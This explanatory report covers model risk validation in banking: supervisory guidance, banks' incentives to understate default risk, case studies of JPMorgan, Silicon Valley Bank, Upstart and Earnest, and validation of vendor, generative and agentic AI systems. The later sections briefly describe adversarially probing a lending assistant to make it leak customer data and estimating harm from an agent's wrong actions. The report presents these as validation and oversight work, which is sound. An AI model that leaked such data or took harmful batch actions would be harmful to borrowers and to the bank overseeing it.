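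The PRA overstates the role of testing when it calls deteriorating performance a consequence of poor testing during development. Better testing would catch some of it, but the invented lender's model deteriorated because employers stopped vetting applicants, which happened months after the tests. The slides also don't report how many firms had each problem, so they show what worried the supervisors but not how common each problem was. The same is true of the CFPB's examinations of American lenders.

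The ECB (2025) set out its first detailed expectations for machine learning in July 2025, in a revised guide to internal models. The ECB expects these models to be explainable enough for their use and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Large euro-area banks use internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted assets for credit, so the guide has a wide reach.

According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Tecnical note on the Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025), validators should challenge the model's complexity, the settings developers chose for the training software, and the stability of the results. They should test the model on held-out and later data, and examine how much random choices in training affect it. Developers should record the random seeds and data order so that someone else can reproduce the model. The bank should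 assess its explanation tools at least once a year.

These expectations address several of the weaknesses researchers have found, including underspecification, though neither the check on randomness nor the later data would expose the lender's channel. The expectations are recent and describe what validators should do, so future inspections will have to establish whether validators do it well.

### Why a bank might want a low estimate

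Validators can miss a problem because it is hard to detect or because the bank would rather not find it. The temptation is clear in capital models, where lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) reduce risk-weighted assets and let the bank lend more or pay out more with the same capital.

Two well-known studies suggest that banks respond to this temptation. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) examined loan portfolios where banks used their own models. According to Beyer and Kund's summary, the estimated PDs fell while actual default rates and borrowers' interest rates rose. The interest rates are the most revealing result, because lending staff who charged more for these loans presumably knew that the loans were riskier than the PDs implied.

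Validators could turn this into a test, without waiting for defaults, by checking whether the bank charges high rates to borrowers with low PDs. The test would be useless at a lender that sets its rates automatically from the model, because the rates would repeat the model's mistakes.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks share. Because the banks lend to the same borrower, their estimates should be similar, and differences can reveal a bank that is too optimistic. Beyer and Kund cite the study as evidence that American banks, like European ones, take advantage of the freedom that models give them.

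Beyer and Kund's own results may reflect some of the same behavior. Banks with more spare capital received larger add-ons, although one would expect strong banks to have better models. They consider whether these banks only looked strong because their models understated risk. They also urge some skepticism about the older research, because new capital rules have replaced those in force at the time.

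Machine learning models could give banks more room to choose a convenient estimate. Beyer and Kund mention a theoretical paper by Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) in which a bank can have many possible models but show the supervisor only one. Research on predictive multiplicity suggests this is realistic. If a bank trains twenty about equally accurate models and submits the one that requires the least capital, a validator who sees only that model may find nothing wrong with it, because she would need the records of the other nineteen to see how the bank chose it.

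The temptation to underestimate PDs is weaker for models that decide who gets a loan. A lender that does so loses money on the loans, so its owners have good reason to want accurate figures. Managers may still prefer optimistic ones if their pay depends on how much they lend.

### Rigor and reporting lines

SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, puts the rigor of a review above organizational structure, so a bank may now argue that its validators are objective even if they are organizationally close to the developers. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want the people who challenge a model to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and they mention conflicting incentives between development and validation staff as a risk.

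The ECB's findings partly support the American view. Four of the eight banks with counterparty models had a validation function that did not challenge the developers' tests enough. A skeptical colleague in the developers' own department may find an error that a separate unit would approve.

Rigor is much harder to check than reporting lines. An organization chart shows an examiner whom the validators report to, but to judge whether their review was rigorous, she has to repeat a good part of it, which took the ECB's teams 14 weeks on site. Reporting lines also affect what happens after a rigorous review. Validators who work for the head of lending may find the problem with the partner-employer channel and then agree to describe it as a minor limitation.

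The two studies on incentives do not settle the disagreement, because neither compares banks that organize validation differently. Reporting lines can also only partly resolve the conflict of interest they examine. Separating validators from developers prevents people from judging their own work, but both groups still work for a bank that benefits when its estimated default probabilities are low. The studies therefore support outside inspections more strongly than they support any particular internal structure.

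### Relying on the bank's own confirmation

European supervisors have since decided to inspect fewer model changes before banks use them. Previously, a bank that wanted to make a material change to a credit model for capital purposes had to wait for the ECB's approval, often while running the old and new models side by side. A reform that the ECB (2026) announced in March took effect on October 1, 2026, and lets a bank adopt such a change shortly after it submits a complete application. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the new model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it.

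The ECB justifies the change partly by its earlier review, which it says substantially improved both the models and the functions that independently review them. It also wants to direct inspectors to riskier cases. More than 90% of its 74 on-site investigations in 2025 began because a bank had asked for approval of a new model or a material change, which left few inspectors for other models. The ECB can still require a full investigation before a sensitive change.

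A floor limits what a bank can gain from a mistaken or convenient confirmation. Until inspectors have examined the new model, its risk weights cannot fall below 98% of the current ones. If a portfolio has risk-weighted assets of €10 billion and the new model would reduce them to €8.5 billion, the bank must use €9.8 billion. When a bank extends a model to new portfolios, the floor is 100% of the current weights. An overly optimistic model can therefore reduce risk-weighted assets by at most 2% before the inspection, which may reverse that reduction.

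But the floor is based on the old model, so it does not help when the old model is wrong too. If the invented lender were a bank under these rules and retrained its model in January 2027, the new version would still give channel borrowers a PD of 2%. Its risk weights would stay about the same, so the floor would have no effect. The floor also protects only the bank's capital. European rules require banks to use these PDs in their credit decisions too, so a flawed new version would affect applicants at once.

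The reform makes the validators' opinion more important and outside checks of it less frequent. The ECB plans, among other things, to look for models whose results differ from those of other banks. This should find a bank that is unusually optimistic, but it will miss an error that many banks share, such as leaving the same bad years out of their data. To find such errors, the ECB could also inspect a small random sample of the changes that banks had confirmed themselves. If it published how often its inspectors disagreed with the confirmation, and whether the validators had already reported the problem, it would provide the direct measure of validators' work that the 2021 figures lack.

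## Documented failures: what validators saw and when

The European inspections covered hundreds of models, but the published results contain little detail about how any one of them failed. A few other failures are public in enough detail to trace a model from approval to loss. The two best-documented cases, at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, involved conventional models. The machine learning cases involve online lenders, and much less is publicly known about how those models were validated.

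### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. According to a bank summary in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by year-end and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. In January 2012, the growing portfolio pushed the bank's value-at-risk over its limit.

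The office was waiting for approval of a new value-at-risk model that gave lower figures. The model was conventional and did not use machine learning. The sender of one internal email estimated that the office's value-at-risk on January 26 would be about $76 million under the new model, compared with more than $115 million under the old one. The sender expected approval the following Monday and wrote that "limit issues should therefore cease". The sender of another January email about the model advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR". QR was the bank's quantitative research group.

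The bank's validators, called the Model Review Group, approved the model at the end of January. A year later, the bank's own task force criticized their review. The validators had done only limited backtesting, and they had not compared the new model's figures with the old model's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They noticed that staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, which they called "error prone", but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation. Nobody checked whether it did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had made the validators hurry.

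Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a wrong formula in one spreadsheet lowered the value-at-risk. To measure how far a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which halved every measured movement and therefore the estimated volatility. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

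A validator who had recalculated one day's movements from the original rates would have seen the difference at once. The 2011 American guidance, already in force, recommended this kind of check under process verification. Reviewing the model's theory could not have revealed the error, because the developer had intended to use the average.

A backtest could also have exposed the model within weeks, but only with accurate daily results. The model's value-at-risk was meant to be a loss that the portfolio exceeded on 5% of days. If the figure was half what it should have been and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded it on about 20% of days, or four days a month instead of one. However, the traders were valuing their positions at the most favorable prices they could find. The resulting gap was $600 million to $800 million, according to a March email. Emails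 about April 10 contain two figures for that day's loss, $5.7 million and $394.7 million. Validators who backtested the model against the traders' figures might well have passed it.

The bank found the error only after the losses had become too large to hide. In April it had reported an average value-at-risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May it disclosed a $2 billion trading loss and, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*, revised the average to $129 million. The loss eventually reached about $6 billion. The traders' positions caused the loss, but for about three months the model removed a limit that might have forced the office to cut them sooner.

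### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One measure of this risk is the economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of a bank's assets minus that of its liabilities. To calculate EVE, the bank must assume how long customers will leave their money in accounts that pay little or no interest. The longer the money stays, the more the bank gains from those cheap deposits when rates rise, offsetting the loss on its bonds.

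Bankers express this sensitivity as a duration, in years. For a small rise in interest rates Δr, the change in EVE is approximately

ΔEVE = −(D_A · A − D_L · L) · Δr

where A and L are the values of the assets and liabilities, and D_A and D_L are their durations. Imagine a bank with $200 billion of assets, $180 billion of deposits and an EVE of $20 billion. Its assets have a duration of four years, and it assumes two years for its deposits. If rates rise by one percentage point, it loses about $4.4 billion, or 22% of its EVE. If it now assumes three years for the deposits, the estimated loss falls to $2.6 billion, or 13%. The bank has not sold a single bond, and its customers are no more likely to stay.

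In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the deposit duration it assumed when measuring interest-rate risk, which lowered the measured risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the bank's failure, the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. It based the change on a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. People chose the new duration, so this was not a failure of machine learning.

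The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the most detailed part of the review, judged the new assumption poorly supported. The bank's deposits had grown so recently that it had little history of them, and its customers were unlike those of other banks. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which tends to shorten the duration of deposits because customers move their money to accounts that pay more. The bank had mostly observed these customers when rates were very low, so it had little evidence of how they would respond to higher rates. A loan-default model trained only on data from good years has the same problem.

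Few people inside the bank were in a position to object. The Federal Reserve found that the bank did not backtest its interest-rate models, rarely tested how sensitive their results were to key assumptions, and had no adequate independent unit to challenge those assumptions. The bank's financial risk group did more to collaborate with the business than to challenge it. Internal auditors had reported wrong data inputs and poor governance of the interest-rate models since December 2020, but they lacked the standing to get the problems fixed. The review does not mention any validator approving or opposing the April change, so the validators' role in it is unclear.

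Examiners could have objected too. The bank told them in January 2022 that it was considering a longer duration, which did not match its experience with deposits. In April it presented a list of its weaknesses, including limited scenarios and poor data controls. The examiners documented no concerns either time. A Federal Reserve monitoring report for the last quarter of 2021 had already recorded that the bank was exceeding its EVE limits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. But the examiners prioritized governance and liquidity, and postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. The bank failed before then.

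The bank had expected rising rates to increase its net interest income, the interest it earns minus the interest it pays. But customers began withdrawing money in the second quarter of 2022, and others moved theirs to accounts that paid interest. In October, managers told examiners that net interest income would fall in the fourth quarter. On November 15, the examiners issued a formal finding that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, because income had fallen when the model predicted a rise. The finding came about seven months after the change to the deposit assumption and less than four months before the bank failed.

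Managers also changed the assumptions of another model after it produced an unfavorable result. At the end of August 2022, the bank's liquidity stress test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October, managers revised two assumptions, which lowered the estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why, but said that changing a model's assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

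On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimates the loss to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion. The deposit assumption was a small factor in the failure. Around 94% of deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to run, and between March and July 2022 the bank removed the hedges that protected its income against rising interest rates.

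A more accurate estimate of the risk might not have helped. The bank had tolerated breaches of its limits for years, and the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them. Managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and was not adjusted for risk. Even excellent validators would have had to persuade managers who would lose money by listening to them, at least in the short run.

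### Upstart's learned underwriting model

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal, car and home-equity loans and matches them with lenders. Its business suffered when pandemic stimulus payments ended and interest rates rose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023). According to a shareholders' complaint published by Docket Alarm (2024), the problem became public on May 9, 2022, when Upstart announced its first-quarter results. Its shares had peaked at $401.49 the previous October.

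Investors sued Upstart over what it had told them about the model. In one complaint, summarized by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they alleged that the model could not adequately account for interest rates and other economic conditions that affect what loans sell for. As a result, they said, fewer loan inquiries led to loans, and Upstart was likely to have to fund some loans with its own money.

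This is different from alleging that the model predicted defaults badly. Suppose a one-year loan has a PD of 6% and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. An investor who wants a 4% return needs an interest rate of about 10.6%, because the 94% of borrowers who repay have to cover the losses on the rest. If market rates rise and the investor now wants 8%, the loan's rate has to rise to about 14.9%. A model that kept offering loans at the old rate would fail commercially even if its PD was exactly right. A backtest of defaults would not reveal this failure, but the platform would quickly notice that investors had stopped buying the loans.

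The investors dropped that first suit in July 2022, but a related one continued in Ohio. In September 2023 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed, without deciding whether the model had failed. Law360's *Judge Statements That AI Lending Platform Is Magical Were Optimistic Puffery* (2023) reports that he considered Upstart's description of its AI as "magical" mere optimism, but found that a court could check the company's claim that the model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems.

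The lawsuits therefore do not establish how defaults on the loans of 2021 and 2022 compared with the model's predictions, which is the main question, or what validators tested at Upstart and the lenders on its platform. One plausible explanation for any excess defaults is that stimulus payments had the same effect as employers' vetting at the invented lender. The payments would have helped people repay while the training data were accumulating, without appearing among the model's inputs, and then they stopped. To test for that in 2021, a validator would have had to ask how much of borrowers' good record depended on government money, and then assume a default rate without it.

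In a second lawsuit, an investor makes nearly the opposite complaint about a newer model, Model 22, which Upstart introduced in May 2025. The investor alleges that the model was too conservative and overreacted to bad economic signals, reducing approvals and therefore revenue (Bloomberg Government, *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks*, 2026). The complaint, published by Rosen Law Firm (2026), contrasts this with Upstart's general claim that its approach leads to more approvals and lower interest rates. The suit covers people who bought shares between May and November 2025, according to Banking Dive. Like the claims in the earlier case, these are allegations.

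If the allegation is right, the error would have been easy to notice but hard to prove. Suppose the invented lender's model started overstating every PD by half. The estimated PD for direct applicants who had never missed a payment would rise from 5% to 7.5%, above the 7% cut-off, and the approval rate would drop from 86% to 30% on the first day. Managers would see the drop but could not tell whether the model had become too cautious or the applicants had become riskier. A backtest a year later would not settle the question, because it would cover only the partner-employer applicants whom the lender still accepted.

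### Earnest's student loan models

Earnest, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company used AI models to decide who received a loan and on what terms, and allegedly never tested them for disparate impact. It also allegedly trained them on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions", so they count as learned models.

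One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. The attorney general's office alleged that, for one product, this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants. An ordinary review of the inputs could easily have approved it, because a college's past default rate probably helps predict whether its students will repay, and a business expert can readily explain why. But the input gives every applicant from a college the same rate, based on other people's loans, and colleges differ in the racial mix of their students.

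A validator can test for this before launch. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The validator removes the default rate of each applicant's college, retrains the model and finds approval rates of 60% and 54%. That input accounts for 9 points of the 15-point gap between the groups. She can also measure how much accuracy the model lost, so the bank can decide whether to keep the input. Lenders usually do not record applicants' race outside mortgage lending, so she would have to estimate it from information such as names and addresses, which makes the result less precise.

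The allegation about human decisions concerns a more basic error, in what the model was trained to predict. A model trained on loan officers' decisions instead of repayment predicts whom the officers would approve, not who will repay. If validators then test it on other decisions by the same officers, a model that copies their prejudices will get an excellent AUC. The European inspectors found similar shared errors in conventional models. To find such an error, validators have to ask where the outcome data came from, because no statistic calculated from those data will reveal it.

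Part of the alleged harm came from Earnest's "knockout rule" rather than a learned model. The rule automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes it as part of a three-stage process that the company had used since 2014. Validators who examined only the scoring model would not have seen the applicants the rule had already rejected. Under the settlement, Earnest stopped using both the rule and the Cohort Default Rate, and must report regularly to the attorney general's office.

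The attorney general's announcement does not mention validators. It also does not say when the company began using the Cohort Default Rate, so readers cannot tell from it how long the problem lasted. It does not estimate how many applicants were refused a loan or paid too much, which is probably the larger harm.

### How the failures got past validation

A model can fail after validation, or without it, for several reasons. Validators may not have run the relevant test, or they may have run it and missed the problem. They may have found the problem, only for the bank to go ahead anyway. Or the bank may have implemented a sound design incorrectly. The public cases fit these categories only roughly:

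| Case | Learned model | How it got past validation | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | No | Broken in implementation; validators had found the risky manual process but approved it | The bank, after large losses |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | No | Not tested; auditors had found related weaknesses but could not get them fixed | Managers and examiners, after income forecasts failed |
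| Upstart, loans of 2021–2022 | Yes | Unknown | Investors, after weak results (alleged) |
| Upstart, Model 22 | Yes | Unknown | An investor, after revenue disappointed (alleged) |
| Earnest | Yes | Not tested for disparate impact (alleged) | State attorney general |

At both banks, someone had written down a relevant weakness well before the loss, but the bank did not make sure it was fixed. JPMorgan's validators approved the spreadsheet-based model themselves, relying on a promise to automate it, so no executive had to overrule them. At Silicon Valley Bank, the auditors' reports stayed open, and the bank also had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. "Found but overruled" is therefore too simple a description of these cases. Banks could give every condition of approval a deadline, after which the model automatically loses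 its approval unless the validators confirm that the work is done.

None of the real machine learning models clearly belongs in the category "tested but missed", which matters most for judging validators' tests. The invented lender's model does belong there, because it passed every test before launch for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. An outsider would need the validators' report to put a real model in this category, and lenders rarely publish one. Earnest's case is evidence that a lender may neglect a test, but not that the test would have missed the problem.

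Recalculating a formula, varying a deposit assumption and comparing approval rates are simple checks, and each would probably have exposed one of these problems early. But these cases don't establish that banks need discipline more than better tests, because simple errors are also the easiest for investigators to identify and explain afterwards. A subtle shift in the relation between hundreds of inputs and default would be harder to explain at a Senate hearing, even if it had cost as much.

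### Why public cases cannot give a detection rate

Suppose that banks' models contain N serious errors before launch, that validators catch a share d of them, and that a share q of the errors they miss eventually become public. The number of public cases is then

N · (1 − d) · q

Outsiders see only the errors that validators missed and that later became public. Four such cases could mean that there were 800 errors, validators caught 90% of them, and one in twenty of the rest became public. At the same rate of publicity, they could also mean that there were 100 errors and validators caught only 20%. Finding more public cases would not show how well validators did, because the number of errors, the share caught, and the share of missed errors that became public would all still be unknown.

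The errors that validators catch stay inside the bank. A bank has no reason to announce that it nearly launched a faulty model, and supervisors keep examination findings confidential. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, explained why in a footnote to his Senate testimony, *Bank Oversight* (2023), quoted in Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023). He said the Fed was sharing confidential material "because the bank went into resolution" and because its failure had threatened the wider financial system. If the same deposit assumption had caused only a few quarters of poor results, the public would probably never have heard of it.

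Each of the other cases also needed an outside event to bring it to light. JPMorgan's loss was large enough to prompt a Senate inquiry with access to internal emails. Upstart is a listed company, so its investors could sue when its shares fell, and Massachusetts law allowed the state's attorney general to pursue Earnest. The invented lender's failure would have met none of these conditions. Its extra defaults would have built up gradually, and its managers might have dealt with them by raising interest rates.

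Many losses also never get traced to a model. When defaults rise in a weak economy, a bank can blame the economy, and it may be right. To separate the two causes, someone has to estimate how many defaults a sound model would have predicted under the same conditions, and a bank that has already written off the loans has little to gain from doing that. People wrongly refused a loan are even less likely to discover the error, since they would have to know what the model did with other applicants. Lawsuits can distort the record in the opposite direction, because shareholders have an incentive to blame a model for losses that had other causes.

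These biases probably hide the failures of learned models more than those of conventional ones. A reader can understand a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, but even a willing lender may not be able to explain why a model with 1,000 inputs misjudged a group of borrowers. Learned models also came into wide use in lending more recently, so fewer of their failures have had time to pass through courts and inquiries. The short list of public cases is therefore not evidence that learned models are safe.

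A bank can measure its own detection rate by planting errors. Someone outside the validation function adds known faults to copies of real models, such as a leaked input, a wrong formula or a missing group of borrowers, and submits them for review among the ordinary ones. If validators find 14 of 20, their detection rate for such faults is about 70%, give or take 20 percentage points. The exercise would take a lot of validators' time, and it would work only if they could not tell which models had been altered. It would also overstate how well they detect the kind of failure that ruined the invented lender's model, because the planted errors can only be ones that people already know to look for.

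## Vendor models, generative models and agents

A bank can plant an error only in a model that it can copy and alter, and it usually can't copy or alter a model it has bought. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies describe vendor products as widespread, and they count purchased data and parameter values as vendor products, as well as complete models. Generative models, which produce text or other content, often come from vendors too. Some work as agents, which take actions such as changing a payment date, so validators have to consider what they can do as well as what they write.

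### What validators lose when a bank buys a model

A vendor may keep its code, training data and methods secret. Without the training data, validators can't check whether its borrowers resemble the bank's own, look for leakage in the old records, or train copies of the model with different random seeds. Without the code, they can't read through it to find a wrong formula like the one at JPMorgan. And if the vendor updates the model without notice, the bank starts using a version its validators haven't reviewed.

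Suppose the invented lender had bought its default model from a vendor that trained it on loans from ten other lenders whose partner employers all vetted applicants. The lender's validators could ask their own partnerships team about vetting. But the people who know about vetting at the other ten lenders work elsewhere, and the vendor may never have heard of it.

The American agencies advise banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own. The bank's staff or an outside party can validate the model. The validators should understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should keep monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with outcomes. If the bank customizes the model, it should document and justify the changes and evaluate them as part of validation.

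The 2011 guidance was more detailed. According to a comparison by IBM, it covered how to choose a vendor, which other techniques to use when access to the code is limited, and how to test outcomes at the bank itself. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations as "streamlined". A bank may now find it harder to justify requests for particular documents to a reluctant vendor.

### Checks that work from outside

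Many of the usual tests need only the model's outputs:

| Check | Without the vendor's code or training data |
|---|---|
| Test on the bank's own past loans | Works |
| Changing one input at a time | Works if the bank can submit made-up applications |
| Explanation tools | Work in the same way, but need many more queries |
| Challenger model | Works |
| Backtesting | Works if the bank records which version produced each score |
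| Monitoring of inputs | Works with early applicants as the reference group |
| Retraining with different seeds | Impossible |
| Inspecting the training records for leakage | Impossible |

The first of these tests can be more informative for a bought model than for one the bank built. A random held-out sample has the same quirks as the training data, whereas the vendor has probably never seen the bank's loans. If the lender's own partner employers had never vetted anyone, a test on 3,000 past channel loans would show 180 defaults against the 60 the vendor's model predicted, and the lender could reject the model before paying for it. But if the employers did vet, the model would pass the test and then fail when vetting stopped, as the lender's own model did.

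Validators can detect unannounced updates by resubmitting a fixed set of applications every night. A scoring model should return the same PDs each time. If an update changes the scores of only 1% of applicants, a random set of 300 applications has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If a score changes, the bank knows that the model has changed, but not whether it has improved. The bank would be better off with a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it keep the old version until validators have tested the new one.

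Such contracts can be slow to negotiate. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers, who said that some AI vendors knew the rules for regulated firms better than others. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring vendors and regulated firms together to agree on minimum standards.

### Why generative models are harder to validate

A large language model usually chooses each successive piece of its answer partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Banks generally start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a developer has trained on an enormous amount of text. They adapt it by writing instructions (a prompt), training it further on their own examples, or supplying documents relevant to each question. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues,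 2025) describes how validators can apply the three components of validation to these systems. All seven authors worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest component to assess. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the data used to train a foundation model. Tools such as SHAP can estimate how much each word of a question contributed to the answer, but this takes a lot of computing, and validators learn little from it about how the model behaves in general. Validators can still review everything the bank added, including the prompt, the documents and the settings that control randomness. They can also ask whether a simpler method would do. For example, a program that summarizes a complaint by copying its key sentences can't invent facts the way a generative model can.

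Outcomes analysis is different for generative models because there may be no single correct answer. A borrower either defaults or repays, but two quite different replies to a customer can both be good, and one reply can be accurate but incomplete and rude. Someone has to judge each reply, which makes testing labor-intensive. But validators don't have to wait a year for outcomes, as they do with a default model, because a grader can assess a reply the day the model writes it.

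Monitoring has to cover a tool's source documents, the questions people ask it and the ways they use it, as well as the model. If someone replaces a policy document that the tool uses, the answers change even though the model is the same, and rewording a question can change them too. Staff may also start using a tool for something nobody validated, such as drafting credit memos with a tool that the bank approved for summarizing complaints. A new use was already a source of model risk under the 2011 guidance, but staff had less temptation to repurpose a model that could only predict loan defaults.

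### Validating an assistant that drafts replies

The invented lender wants an AI assistant to draft replies to borrowers' messages. The assistant combines a vendor's language model with the lender's prompt and policy documents, and employees read each draft before sending it. The lender receives 20,000 messages a month, and 10% of them come from borrowers who are having trouble paying.

Validators decide what counts as a serious error before they see any results. Serious errors might include a wrong amount or date, a promise the lender doesn't make, a missing fact the borrower needs, and information about another customer.

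They then build a test set from real past messages. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend grouping messages by meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar texts similar lists. Validators can then sample from every group. A random sample of 600 messages would include only about 60 from borrowers in trouble, so the lender's validators choose 300 from those borrowers and 300 from others.

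People grade the drafts. For a system that looks up documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest judging whether the documents support each statement in the draft, whether the draft answers the question, and whether the system found the right documents. The last check helps show where an error came from.

Graders also make mistakes, so two of them should assess some of the same drafts. Suppose they both read 200, the first finds errors in 14, the second finds errors in 16, and 10 drafts are on both lists. They agree on 95% of all the drafts, but on only half of the 20 that at least one of them flagged. The validators should discuss the ten drafts on which the graders disagree, and probably tighten the definition of an error before grading the rest.

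The final grades might look like this:

| Messages | Drafts graded | Serious errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower has trouble paying | 300 | 24 | 8% | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| All others | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% |

These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well when errors are rare. For an observed error rate p̂ among n drafts, and with z = 1.96, the limits are

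[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n)

The raw error rate in the sample is 30 out of 600, or 5%, but the sample heavily overrepresents difficult messages. Weighted by the lender's actual mix, the rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 4.1%. The lender can expect roughly 520 faulty drafts a month.

Reviewing even 600 drafts can't rule out a rare and very harmful error. If none of the 300 ordinary drafts reveals another customer's data, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 180 such drafts a month. Validators need to look for these errors deliberately. They can send messages designed to trick the assistant into revealing data, and run software that searches thousands of drafts for anything that looks like a card number, a social security number or an email address.

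#### Automated grading

Because human grading is expensive, banks also use software to grade drafts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three ways to detect hallucinations, statements that sound plausible but are false. One checks each passage for contradictions with the source document. Another has the model answer the same question several times, on the theory that invented facts will vary between answers. In the third, a language model turns the main facts in the draft into questions, answers them separately, and compares the answers with the draft.

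All three could miss an error in the lender's documents. If the policy file lists an old late fee, the draft will match its source, and repeated answers may all give the same wrong amount. To catch the error, someone who knows the current fee has to read the draft.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore insist on checking any automated grader against human grades. Suppose the lender's grader flags 24 of the 30 faulty drafts in the test set, or 80%, and 28 of the 570 sound ones, or 4.9%. It then grades 10,000 new drafts and flags 7% of them. If it is as accurate on the new drafts as on the test set, the true error rate is

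(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (7.0% − 4.9%) / (80% − 4.9%) = 2.8%

Reporting the 7% as the error rate would give a figure more than twice the true one. The corrected estimate has an interval of about 0.3% to 5.2%, which is wider than the one from 600 human grades. Automatically grading a million more drafts would barely narrow it, because the lender knows the grader's false-alarm rate only from 570 drafts, and each percentage point of error in that rate moves the estimate by about 1.3 points.

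An automated grader is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. If people read the 700 flagged drafts, they should find about 220 real errors, compared with 30 in the original test set. That may be enough to reveal a pattern, such as wrong dates whenever a borrower has two loans.

#### Rewording and limits on use

Validators can also reword the test messages, add spelling mistakes or change the order of the documents, and check whether the substance of the reply stays the same. This is the invariance test used on credit models, except that someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

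The results should determine what the lender allows. With an error rate of 8%, it might reasonably decide that the assistant should not draft replies to borrowers in trouble, because a wrong answer about their options could hurt them badly. This would reduce the number of faulty drafts from 520 to 360 a month. If employees catch 70% of those, 108 will reach borrowers. The lender can measure the share that employees catch by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they correct.

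Bhattacharyya and colleagues list other controls, including training users, restricting the tool to its approved task, keeping records of its use and screening its outputs. After launch, the lender's validators could grade a new random sample every month and rerun the test set whenever the model, prompt or documents change. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no error rates from Wells Fargo's own systems, so their paper describes how a bank can validate a generative model but doesn't show how well the method works.

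### When the system can act

Agents often carry out tasks in many steps, so errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task is right only 82% of the time. The true figure may be higher because agents can sometimes detect and correct their own mistakes. Validators therefore have to test whole tasks, giving the agent the same tools and permissions it will have in use.

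Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the standard formula for credit losses to agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their personal views. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the share it loses times the amount owed. For an agent, they use

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

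The blast radius is how far the harm from a mistake spreads. Suppose the lender's agent changes payment dates on request, gets 0.5% of requests wrong, and each mistake costs $40 for every account affected. If each mistake affects one account, the expected harm is $0.20 per request, or $4,000 a month at 20,000 requests a month. If the agent can update accounts in batches and a typical mistake affects 500 of them, the expected harm rises to $2 million a month. Halving the error rate might take months of work, but withdrawing permission for batch updates cuts the expected harm by a factor of 500.

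Nagaraj and Lee also prove that monitoring can't replace prevention when an action is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action in time. Banks can sometimes make that assumption false, for example by holding an agent's outgoing payments for an hour. When a bank can neither delay nor undo an action, the result is a strong argument for not permitting an agent to take it.

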